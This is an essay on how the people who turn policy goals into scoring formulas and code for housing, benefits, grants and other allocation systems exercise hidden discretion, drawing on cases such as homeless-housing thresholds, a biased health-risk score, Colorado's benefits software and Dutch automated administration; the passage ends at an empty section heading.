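# The discretion and incentives of the people who build automated allocation systems

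## How a political goal becomes a formula

An allocation system is software that decides, or recommends, who receives a limited good, service or payment. Governments use these systems to allocate supported housing, welfare benefits, medical care, school places and contracts, and firms use them for similar purposes. For each system, somebody states a goal in ordinary language, and somebody else has to turn it into instructions the software can carry out. An "implementer" is anyone who does that translation, whether programmer, analyst, manager or contractor.

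Implementers have discretion wherever the governing rule permits more than one option. Their discretion is hidden when neither the people affected nor the officials formally responsible see that anyone made a choice. People disagree about how much public policy is made this way and how anyone could hold implementers to account for it.

### One goal, from statute to decision

The goal "house those in greatest need first" is close to federal policy in the United States. In 2012 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) introduced a requirement for coordinated assessment of homeless people. According to Focus Strategies, a consulting firm, the department wanted to share out help more systematically, fairly and transparently, make it easier to access, and give the highest levels of service to the people with the greatest needs.

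*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) explains that local homelessness systems must use an assessment tool to be eligible for federal money. HUD did not supply the ranking. Many communities adopted private scoring tools that HUD does not endorse, according to the *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*, a study of King County, Washington.

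Multnomah County, Oregon, which contains most of Portland, designed its own questionnaire, which has been in use since autumn 2024. The Multnomah County Homeless Services Department's *Inventory-Based Threshold Setting and Priority Housing Pool FAQs* (2026) show how the county turned the goal into a formula. The questionnaire covers housing history, health and other risk factors. Its designers meant it to favour households with the highest barriers to housing and groups over-represented among the county's homeless population. The phrase "greatest need" allows the second aim but does not require it.

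A trained assessor then interviews the household and enters the answers in a shared database. Software uses the questionnaire's formula to calculate a score, which neither the assessor nor the household sees. Staff on the county's Coordinated Access team compare the score with a threshold they have set themselves.

Teams set the threshold score according to how many homes they expect to become available. In the department's example, a team expects 200 homes to come free over six months, and filling each one typically takes 1.5 referrals. The team looks at the scores of recently assessed households and sets the threshold so that about 300 of them (200 × 1.5) will pass. If each home typically took two referrals to fill, 400 households would count as those in greatest need. The department defends this method by arguing that a fixed score can produce long lists of eligible people, many of whom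 never get a referral.

Households above the cutoff join a priority pool, and the team refers them to housing providers as homes come up. The rest get no further contact through the pool. The system prioritises and matches about a quarter of the people it assesses.

San Francisco scores people on how chronic their homelessness is, how vulnerable they are and what barriers to housing they face. Staff then set a separate band of scores for each group, most recently in the *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing, 2026). A veteran needs 90 points to qualify for permanent supportive housing, a home with services attached. Adults outside the veterans' and county-assistance programmes need 123, because the city has proportionally more housing for veterans.

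In January 2026, the department changed the score range that qualifies people aged 18 to 24 for rapid rehousing, which is temporary help with rent, from 115–122 points to 0–90. Newly assessed young people who score in the old range no longer qualify. The department says it made the change because more places are coming, which explains a wider range but not one that starts at the bottom of the scale. The change may well be justified, since short-term help may suit people with fewer difficulties, but it is a policy judgement, and staff made it by memo. In Chicago, the homelessness organisation All Chicago explicitly tells its partners that a leadership team may change the scoring but that the factors counted should stay the same.

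### The working vocabulary

An objective function is the formula whose value a system tries to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that every permitted allocation must meet, even if meeting it makes the objective's value worse. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) shows how much can depend on whether a value becomes the objective or a constraint. A city can let private firms run its transport for maximum profit, on condition that they give poor districts an agreed level of service, or it can run the transport itself to maximize access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but a firm under contract has no reason to provide more access than the contract requires.

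A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the policy is about. Nobody can measure need directly, so agencies measure things that tend to go with it. The Non-Profit Housing Association of Northern California's *Coordinated Entry Systems Brief* (2026) lists time spent homeless, disability, and mental, behavioural and physical health. A weight is a number that sets how much one aim or group counts relative to another.

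The choice of weights can change who gets a home, even when the goal and the facts about each household stay the same. In an invented example, household A has been homeless for 36 months and has no serious health conditions, while household B has been homeless for 6 months and has three. If the formula gives one point per month and five per condition, A scores 36 and B scores 21, so A gets the home. If it gives twelve points per condition, B scores 42 and gets the home instead.

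The whole problem fits on one line. Let *s*ᵢ be the score of household *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if that household gets a home and 0 if it does not. With 200 homes to give, the task is to

maximise *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*x*ₙ, subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ 200.

The solution is to house the 200 highest scorers. So a ranked list with a cut-off has an objective function even if nobody wrote one down, and the weights in the scores determine what the list favours.

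George Dantzig, the American mathematician who did much to found the field, tried the method on himself. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls wanting to lose weight in the early 1950s and asking a computer for the menu that would leave him feeling fullest on under 1,500 calories a day. Fullness has no unit, so he used the weight of the food minus its water as a proxy. His data listed vinegar as having no water, so the menu included 500 gallons of it. After he removed vinegar, the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day, because the nutritional requirements had no upper limit for salt. His doctor told him a limit wasn't needed because most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt.

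Dantzig caught these mistakes because he planned to eat the diet his model produced. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought that was eccentric, since people in their field solved models for others to use.

A principal is a party that hands over a task, and an agent is a party that carries it out on the principal's behalf but has its own interests and information. HUD is a principal, and the county is its agent. The county is also a principal to the team that sets the threshold and to any contractor that writes the software. In each relationship, the agent is likely to know things about the work that the principal does not.

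### Where optimisation came from

Mathematical optimisation developed separately in Soviet industrial planning and American military planning, and in both places the goal had to come from outside the mathematics. In the late 1930s, engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, how to divide work among machines of differing productivity. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), the translation of his 1939 booklet, gives a small example in which seven machines make the two parts of one item. A simple division of labour yields 77 complete items a day, while the best yields 86. For a factory that makes two products with no prescribed mix, he maximises *az* + *by*, where *z* and *y* are the quantities and *a* and *b* the values in roubles. Somebody must supply *a* and *b* before the calculation can start. In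 the plywood problem the plan had already fixed the mix, which was "not the engineers' concern", as *L. V. Kantorovich* (Gardner, 1990) puts it. At the Pentagon, Dantzig had built a model of Air Force planning by late 1946, but it had no objective. *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1981) describes how those in authority issued ad hoc "ground rules" to pick among an astronomical number of feasible plans, until he decided in mid-1947 to make the objective explicit. This made the goal much clearer but did not settle which objective to choose. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans, 1975), the lecture by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize with Kantorovich, described the Soviet method as a way to attain "the goal set by the planning body". Kantorovich's own lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (Kantorovich, 1975), listed the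 choice of objective function among the difficulties that remained, and added that success depended on giving people a personal interest in correct and complete information.

### Four kinds of system

Most allocation systems are not optimisers in Dantzig's sense. The Portland and San Francisco systems are rule-based. People wrote the conditions in advance, and the software checks each applicant against them. People set the policy when they choose the points and cut-offs. Singham, McDonald and Elliot (2025), in *Tradeoffs between equity and efficiency in Coordinated Entry of homeless housing systems*, treat this score-based routing as a balance that somebody has to strike between equity and efficiency.

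A predictive score estimates how likely some event is, such as an emergency hospital stay, using a statistical model that analysts fit to past records. The Allegheny Housing Assessment in Pennsylvania, which Cheng and colleagues studied, is one example. To build such a score, an implementer chooses which event will stand for need and which measure of error the fitting process will minimise. Laufer and colleagues point out that designers sometimes pick an error measure simply because it is easy to compute with.

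A true optimiser compares whole allocations with one another. Dantzig's example was assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are 70! ways to do it, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰, and no computer could inspect them all. Yet by 1981 standard software took about a second to find the best one, judged by the value that somebody had attached to each man in each job.

A recent American case suggests that a political goal can become a formula even when the system is a language model that takes its instructions in prose. In April 2025 the federal government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million, according to the court's ruling (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had run grant descriptions through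 ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) printed the prompt, which asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and required a reply of under 120 characters beginning with yes or no.

The words "at all" set a very low cut-off. A former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined the criterion, DEI, in the prompt and did not know how the platform interpreted it, the Miami Herald reported.

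The government argued in court that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge McMahon disagreed, and the SDNY Blog quotes her finding that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that she held the cancellations unconstitutional. Her question of who chose the software's criteria also applies to a points table, a predictive model or an optimiser.

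### The argument and its premises

The case for watching implementers closely rests on five premises.

1. A stated goal leaves open choices that change who gets what. "Greatest need first" fits either ranking of households A and B.
2. Implementers settle many of those choices. The scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis call such people system-level bureaucrats, because their decisions in software settle cases in bulk.
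3. Implementers' incentives differ from the public's.
4. Participants respond to what the system measures, in some cases by gaming it (changing the measured input without changing what it is meant to measure), so results drift further from the goal.
5. The public and its representatives cannot easily see any of this.

The conclusion is that oversight must reach the implementers, including their instructions, contracts and working choices, and not only the system's output.

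Premises 1 and 2 establish only that implementers have discretion, which might be welcome, since the team in Portland surely knows more about the supply of homes than a legislator does. Discretion becomes a systematic problem only if something pulls the choices or the results away from the goal, and premises 3 and 4 each identify something that does. The conclusion depends most on premise 5, because if councillors and voters could infer the choices from the results, they could correct the results and leave the implementers alone.

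The housing systems are only partly open to the households they score. The Multnomah County Homeless Services Department withholds each household's score, saying that the score alone does not determine access and could create false hope, but it publishes its method for setting the threshold. San Francisco publishes its bands and their history. It lets a case manager, clinician or provider request a review of a household's status, but does not let the household request one itself. The City of San Francisco's *Coordinated Entry Recommendations Timeline and First Steps* (2026) includes a proposal to ensure that households understand how scoring works and why scores change, which suggests that many do not understand this now.

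An incentive can be as ordinary as a deadline, a budget or loyalty to one's own department, so the argument doesn't require bad faith or a programmer who wants power. Dantzig wrote that a commander who is asked for the goal will say it is to win the war. If pressed, a Navy man will call for battleships and an Air Force general for bombers. Dantzig's point was that people come to treat means as goals. Each officer also names the means his own service uses, though both may be sincere.

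Laufer and colleagues separate careless omissions from deliberate ones. For example, a shirt company's analyst minimises the cost of cloth, and the solution uses a new factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula is the same whether or not the analyst knew about the conditions, so an overseer who wants to know if the omission was deliberate needs evidence about the people who built the model.

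Kantorovich got into trouble over an omission that seems to have been innocent. Officials at a Leningrad railway-car plant used his method to cut sheet metal and halved their scrap, which steel plants in the region had relied on. The calculation minimised waste at one plant and included no term for the steel plants that used the waste. Party headquarters summoned him for allegedly sabotaging the economy, and by Gardner's account he escaped only because the military needed him for its atomic programme.

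## The choices that a stated goal leaves open

The goal of saving metal in Leningrad left open whether the calculation should cover one factory or the steel plants as well, so somebody had to decide that before anyone did the arithmetic. Laufer and colleagues find such choices at four stages: when people model a problem, measure its quantities, compute a solution and apply it. Premise 1 also requires that each option fit the stated goal and that the choice between them affect who gets the home, the treatment or the money.

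### What the system may decide, and what stands for the goal

A modeller has to pick a decision variable, the quantity the system can set. In the housing systems, that variable is which households get the homes that become available. The model takes the number of homes as given, so the software can never recommend building more homes or paying people's rent, even if either would do more for those in greatest need.

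Modellers also split large problems into smaller ones. Laufer and colleagues describe a transit authority that must set road tolls and decide how many lanes to reserve for shared cars. Tolls affect how many people drive, and so how useful the reserved lanes are. An authority that fixes the lanes and then finds the best toll may do worse than one that chooses both together. A similar problem arises when modellers treat repeated decisions as if they were independent. PredPol, a commercial program, used past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. Police find more crime where they patrol, so following a recommendation can add records that lead the program to recommend the same area again.

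The choice of proxy has the best-documented effects. American health systems used a commercial risk score to select patients for extra care, such as more nursing time. The goal was to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict future medical costs. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2019) reports that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. In the researchers' simulation, closing that gap raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%.

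The same researchers then trained new models on the same records, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A hospital could describe either model as finding the patients who most need help.

The developer confirmed the bias on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the score, to show that the score did not discriminate or stop using it. Laufer and colleagues note that the researchers could trace the cause because they had the algorithm's objective function as well as its inputs and outputs, which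 outsiders rarely get.

Cost is a convenient stand-in for illness because insurers already hold clean records of it, while illness is harder to count. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas observed a similar substitution during six months with a corporate data science team, described in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). The team wanted to find better sales leads for car dealers, and that aim gradually became predicting whether a person's credit score was above a cut-off. Staff negotiated the definition of the problem as they went along, and they rarely had ethical considerations explicitly in mind.

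Even an unbiased proxy causes problems when a system selects the highest estimates. Laufer and colleagues recount that when investors tried the economist Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a portfolio, it did worse than splitting the money equally, because it put the most money into the assets whose returns the investors had overestimated most. Housing the highest scorers creates the same problem, since some households will be at the top because of an error in their favour. Designers can ignore this or build the uncertainty into the model, and the goal of "greatest need first" doesn't specify which they should do.

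### Ranks and shares

Suppose an agency has 60 homes, and its assessors have rated 50 people as high need, 100 as medium need and 50 as low need. The agency could house everyone in one category before it starts on the next. Or it could give each category a share of the homes, say 50% for high need, 30% for medium and 20% for low.

| Need | People | Homes by strict ranking | Chance of a home | Homes by shares | Chance of a home |
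|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 100% | 30 | 60% |
| Medium | 100 | 10 | 10% | 18 | 18% |
| Low | 50 | 0 | 0% | 12 | 24% |

Under these shares, a person in low need has a better chance than a person in medium need. The low-need category gets fewer homes, but only half as many people compete for them. Whoever set the shares may not have intended or even noticed this. Shares of 50%, 35% and 15% would give people in greater need a better chance, at 60%, 21% and 18%.

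Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, give general formulas for both methods. Let *B* be the number of homes and *n*ᵢ the number of people in category *i*, with category 1 ranked highest. Under strict ranking, the chance of a home for a person in category *i* is

- 1, if there are enough homes for categories 1 to *i*;
- (*B* − *n*₁ − … − *n*ᵢ₋₁) / *n*ᵢ, if the homes run out within category *i*;
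- 0, if they run out earlier.

Under shares, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of category *i* and *W* is the sum of all the weights, the chance is

min(1, *w*ᵢ*B* / (*n*ᵢ*W*)).

The *n*ᵢ in the denominator explains the reversal in the example, because a weight sets how many homes a category gets, and the people in that category then share them. The formulas also show whose chances fall when someone new arrives. Under strict ranking, one more person in high need takes a home from the medium category and lowers everyone's chance there by one percentage point. With fixed shares, new arrivals reduce only the chances of people in their own category.

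Moon and Guha then consider groups that cut across the categories. A group's overall chance is the average over its members, so it depends on how many of them are in the favoured categories. One can compare two groups by the gap between their chances or by the ratio. If one group's chance is 40% and the other's is 1%, the gap is 39 points and the ratio is 40. If both chances rise by one point, the gap stays the same but the ratio falls to 20.5. Under strict ranking, small changes in supply can therefore cause large changes in relative chances when homes are very scarce. With shares, the ratio stays nearly constant until some category has all the homes it needs.

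One illustration uses shelter data from Toronto and assumes that families come before single adults. With homes for 5% of the shelter population, refugee claimants would have a 5.5% chance of getting one and everyone else 4.4%. An official could fairly report this as a gap of about one percentage point, while a person in the shelter could just as fairly complain that refugee claimants had a 26% better chance. If the city instead used weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, that advantage would fall to 13%.

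Moon and Guha chose those weights arbitrarily, so the 13% is weak evidence of what a real system would do. Scarcity alone doesn't create extreme ratios either. In the Toronto example, the ratio stays flat while only families are getting homes, because refugee claimants and others are both well represented among families. It becomes extreme only when a group has hardly anyone in the top category. But in real systems too, the choice between ranks and shares, which looks technical, can double a group's relative disadvantage.

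### Constraints as weights

A constraint implies a number for its importance, just as a weight does, though nobody has to state it. Suppose a programme has ten places, each worth 5 units of benefit if it goes to group X and 3 if it goes to group Y. The best total is 50, with every place going to X. If the council reserves four places for Y, the best total becomes 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42, so it falls by 8 units, or 2 for each reserved place.

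That figure of 2 is the constraint's shadow price, the amount by which the best achievable total falls when the constraint tightens by one unit. It is also the weight that the reservation implicitly adds to each place for Y. If the council replaced the reservation with a bonus of 2 for each place given to Y, a place would count for 5 whichever group received it, and giving four to Y would be as good as any other split. A smaller bonus would leave Y with nothing, and a larger one would give it all ten places. By reserving four, the council acts as if it valued a place for Y at 2 units more than the measured benefit.

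Along with the solution, standard software for linear problems reports shadow prices, which measure how much the result would improve if each constraint were loosened slightly. The analyst may therefore know how much a reservation worsens the result, even if the councillors who voted for it do not.

Constraints and weights behave differently when the facts change. If the benefit to Y falls from 3 to 1, the shadow price of the reservation doubles to 4, although the council has made no new decision. If the benefit rises to 6, the shadow price is zero, because Y would get the places anyway. A quota fixes the number of places, so the shadow price varies with the benefit, whereas under a bonus the price is fixed and the number of places varies. A goal such as "make sure group Y is not left out" is compatible with both.

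Turning a constraint into an objective rewards a system for doing more than the minimum, as in the city transport example, but this cannot work for every value at once. Laufer and colleagues point out that if safety were a carmaker's only objective, its cars would stay parked. Somebody has to decide which values to trade against one another and at what rate. Whoever decides can do so openly, as the American transplant network did when it asked the public to help weigh the factors in organ allocation.

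### Cut-offs, ties, blanks and shortcuts

Some choices look too small to count as policy. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (Johnson and Zhang, 2022) describes how American officials who run waiting lists for scarce housing vouchers choose which attributes earn priority, group continuous measures such as income into categories, and write the rules that turn categories into priority levels. This grouping puts people just on either side of a cut-off in different categories and removes distinctions within each category.

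Moving a cut-off can greatly change people's chances of getting a home. In the example with 60 homes, suppose the assessors lower the bar so that 70 people count as high need instead of 50. Under strict ranking, the original 50 go from a guaranteed home to a chance of about 86%. The 20 who moved up get the same chance, up from 10%, and the 80 people still in medium need get no homes.

An agency then needs a rule for breaking ties. Moon and Guha assume that everyone in the category where the homes run out has an equal chance of getting one. That is reasonable for a model, but a real agency has to choose a method, such as a lottery or waiting time. If it doesn't, the software will probably take people in the order the database happens to store them.

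The order in which a program processes constituencies can change who is elected to parliament. Italy's electoral law fixes each party's or coalition's national total of proportional seats and then spreads those seats across 27 constituencies. Within a constituency, the seats left over after whole-number quotas go to the largest remainders, but a party that has already reached its national total cannot receive any of them. The law does not specify how officials should order these steps across constituencies. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, programmed three readings of the text and ran them on the votes from the 2022 election. Under the first reading, which handles one constituency at a time, reversing the order of constituencies replaced six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. The second reading left two seats that no rule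 in the text could fill. The third, which Italian officials use, gives the same result in any order unless there are ties.

The simulation matched the real result in 389 of the 391 seats it covered, so the differences are unlikely to come from bad programming. Coppola claims only that the readings are possible as algorithms, not that a court would accept them. National party totals also held steady under the procedures that officials have documented. Still, no single sentence in the provision is obscure, and a lawyer could read it many times without seeing that the order mattered.

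The programmer must also decide how to score missing answers. Under the earlier formula, which gives one point per month of homelessness and five per health condition, household B scored 21. Household C has been homeless for 20 months and skipped the health questions. If the programmer counts a blank as no conditions, C scores 20 and ranks below B. If the programmer fills in an average of one condition, C scores 25 and ranks above B. The programmer could also leave C out until somebody completes the form, but that is hard on people who struggle with forms.

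Some problems are too big to solve exactly, so implementers take shortcuts. Suppose an agency has $10,000 for rent arrears. Household A needs $6,000, and helping it scores 7 points under the agency's formula. Households B and C need $5,000 each, and helping either one scores 5. A common shortcut is to fund households in order of points per dollar until the money runs out. The agency would fund A first and have $4,000 left, which is too little for a full grant to B or C. The total is 7 points, while funding B and C would have given 10.

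Another shortcut is a relaxation, which drops a condition to make the problem easier. If the agency could pay part of a household's arrears, the best plan would help A in full and B four-fifths of the way, for a total of 11. No allocation without partial grants can reach 11, and removing B's partial grant again leaves A as the only household helped.

Computer scientists can often prove that an approximation will come within a stated factor of the best total. Laufer and colleagues complain that people use approximations without reporting such guarantees, especially in private settings where speed matters most. Even a reported guarantee covers only the total, so two plans within 1% of the best may help different households. Implementers also save effort by having a system process less text, as when DOGE's tool for reviewing veterans' contracts used only the opening part of each one.

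### The speed limit experiment

"Greatest need first" is a vague goal, so it might be a poor test of how much discretion implementers have. A speed limit is about as exact as a legal rule can be. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers had two weeks to automate the enforcement of the same speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

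The programmers all received the same data on speed limits and the same speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute. Each worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a spoken briefing on it.

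Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The researchers later wrote that a typical driver could collect more than 500 tickets in the hour. Programmers had to decide whether a minute of continuous speeding was one offence or dozens, whether speeding for longer made the offence worse, and how far over the limit a driver could go before it counted. On hilly stretches, the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to that speed. The people who wrote the traffic laws had never needed to settle these questions, because they expected a police officer to catch a car once and use some judgement.

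Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under the programs they had written. They said no, apart from one who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

The experiment is limited evidence because the students had no legal training and no client to ask, and nobody was going to pay the tickets. Part of the spread must also come from the researchers' instructions, since a group told to follow the letter of the law would issue more tickets than one told to follow its intent. But a real client who asks only for software to "enforce the speed limit" leaves the programmer to choose between letter and intent as well.

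### Whether a better specification closes the gap

These are partly failures of instruction, because programmers have less to decide when the people in charge write down exactly what they want. In the speed limit experiment, the written specification reduced the variation between programs but did not eliminate it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a study in which legally trained people turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. The same paper reports that Mlang, a system built to run the French tax code, passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018.

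A specification can completely take away several of programmers' choices, such as how to break ties, what to do with a blank answer, in what order to process cases and when two speed readings count as one offence. The main difficulty is noticing these choices. Italy could remove the ambiguity in its electoral law with a sentence or two.

Other choices only move from the programmer to whoever writes the specification. If a specification requires the programmer to use predicted cost, weight a health condition at five points and reserve four places for group Y, its writer has already made those choices and the programmer has little discretion. The goal itself is no more precise than before. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the sport's automated system for calling balls and strikes, finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the way the technology enforces it. A programmer who followed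 that system's specification perfectly would reproduce the gap.

Moving a choice from code to a written specification can still be very useful, because whoever writes the specification may hold public office and have a duty to explain, and a specification is easier to read than code. Robohub reports that the speed limit researchers warned against leaving the coding of law to outside parties, because seemingly minor details called for someone with real authority to make rules. A computer scientist and a lawyer checked the researchers' own specification, but neither was a legislator, which shows how easily that authority can be missing.

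The author must also be able to tell whether the software follows the specification, and lawyers seem to find that hard. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into an advice tool. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the teams with a law student mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. The participants were students working on a short task, and the researchers deliberately chose a statute with some vague parts, so experienced teams might do better.

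Better tools may help too. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed so that lawyers can check code against the law it implements. Its designers gave French lawyers a two-hour course and then showed them code containing a deliberate mistake. Seven lawyers said the code did exactly what the law required, and two of them spotted the mistake. The designers found this encouraging after so little training, and the lawyers were working with unfamiliar American tax law, but the other five would have approved faulty code.

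Rules already in force can contain choices that nobody has noticed, even when they define a benefit by formula. *Rules, Computation and Politics* studies the program that calculates housing benefit in France. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani could not get the source code, so they rebuilt the calculation from the legal texts and met the ministry officials who write the housing rules. They found three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed.

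## How discretion moves from caseworkers to system designers

Whoever programmed the French housing benefit settled several small points that the law had left open. Premise 2 is that implementers settle many such points. People made a similar claim about welfare offices before computers did much of the work there.

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that caseworkers make policy by the way they apply it. His argument covers public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive. These employees have too many cases, and the rules never quite fit, so they invent routines that "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If everyone in a grants office assumes that well-off parents will pay for their children's studies, that assumption is the policy for students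 who apply there, regardless of the law.

### The student grant and the speeding fine

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines how Lipsky's argument applies once the caseworkers have gone. It describes three kinds of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge each case themselves and use computers mainly to keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but they work through software whose templates and decision rules leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, computers decide routine cases with no human involvement, and the remaining staff build the systems, manage production, or deal with questions and complaints.

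Dutch student grants went through all three stages. Officials once decided for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

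Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and staff who processed forms replaced the officials. Later, students began entering their own data, so the agency needed fewer of these staff too.

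Speeding fines in the Netherlands changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge heard the remaining cases. The country then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central agency's computer sent out fixed fines. Under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing.

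Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts are the new street-level bureaucrats. These people choose definitions, give vague terms a meaning and decide how to link processes.

Bovens and Zouridis's two histories show clearly that caseworkers lost discretion, but are less clear about who gained it. Some of it went to lawmakers, who wrote the 1986 assessment rules and fixed the fines, and some probably disappeared. Their one concrete example of designers gaining discretion is how the student grant system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. An administrative court rejected that interpretation, so the designers may simply have misread the law.

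*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit applications in 2014, and that computers decide about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Other agencies use the income figure from the tax decision for means-tested payments, so a choice about how to calculate income for tax can also affect those payments.

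They also find that two groups, developers and data analysts, have growing discretion. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of developers works in a separate building, thinks up new applications and proposes them to management. Data analysts look for patterns in the records that suggest fraud or error. Fraud-risk rules already determine which tax returns an official will check by hand, and the tax authority plans to replace those rules with data analysis. Officials who still have discretion may therefore have no say in which cases they use it on.

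However, a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that operational staff in such agencies kept room for interpretation and that computers hid this discretion instead of moving it. An official who enters the facts of a case can still choose how to describe them.

### What counts as discretion

The travel expenses example shows why "discretion" needs an exact definition. A person exercises discretion on a point when

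- the governing rule permits at least two options;
- nobody with authority over that person has already picked one;
- the person's choice settles which option the system applies.

Discretion is different from error and from obedience. A programmer who codes something the law forbids has made an error, because that option was never legally available. If a manager picks the option and the programmer codes it, the programmer is following an order and the discretion is the manager's.

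Delegated authority is a right to make a choice, given to someone by a law or a superior. A manager who approves a design without reading it has this authority but doesn't use it. The team that sets Portland's housing threshold uses authority that its department openly gives it. People can also make choices that nobody authorized them to make, as a programmer may do when she decides alone that a blank answer means "no health conditions".

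A few lines of code can contain an order, an act of discretion and an error. Suppose a law grants a benefit to households with a low monthly income and does not count child support as income. A manager with the authority to define "low" tells the programmer to use anything under $2,000. The programmer averages income over three months, which neither the law nor the manager addressed, and forgets to leave out child support. The $2,000 limit is an order, the averaging is discretion and the missing exemption is an error. A household that is refused the benefit will probably not know which of them was the cause.

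### Colorado's benefits software

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that programmers routinely change rules when they translate them into code. Her main example is the system Colorado used for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. State programmers wrote the policy into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them.

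Between September 2004 and April 2007, more than 900 incorrect rules went into the system, and hundreds of thousands of decisions and calculations were wrong. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer on the basis of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Some errors favoured applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

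Citron explains that programming languages have a limited vocabulary, and that programmers lack knowledge of policy and prefer yes-or-no questions. Food stamp law, for instance, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and skip the exceptions. Citron adds that officials can also distort a rule, and that a programmer may then automate the distorted version.

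Nearly all of Colorado's 900 rules were errors by the definition above, because the law did not permit them and so the programmers were not choosing among lawful options. Citron calls such changes inadvertent. A cancer patient still lost her insurance, as she would have if somebody had decided to take it away. But the distinction between errors and lawful choices matters for oversight, because a tester who compares the code with the law can find an error but not a lawful choice that nobody noticed.

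The repairs did involve some discretion. The *Denver Post* reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, and the correction came in March 2007. Nobody had the right to keep an unlawful rule, but the Medicaid table alone had 175 known defects in 2005, so somebody had to decide which to fix first.

Caseworkers reviewed the system's decisions before they became final. Citron argues that people tend to trust a computer's answer, which would explain why so many mistakes got through. But some caseworkers trusted the system so little that they entered fictitious data to get around its errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. A caseworker who can enter false data to reach the lawful result can also do so to reach a different one, so caseworkers still had some control over individual cases.

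### The detention tool

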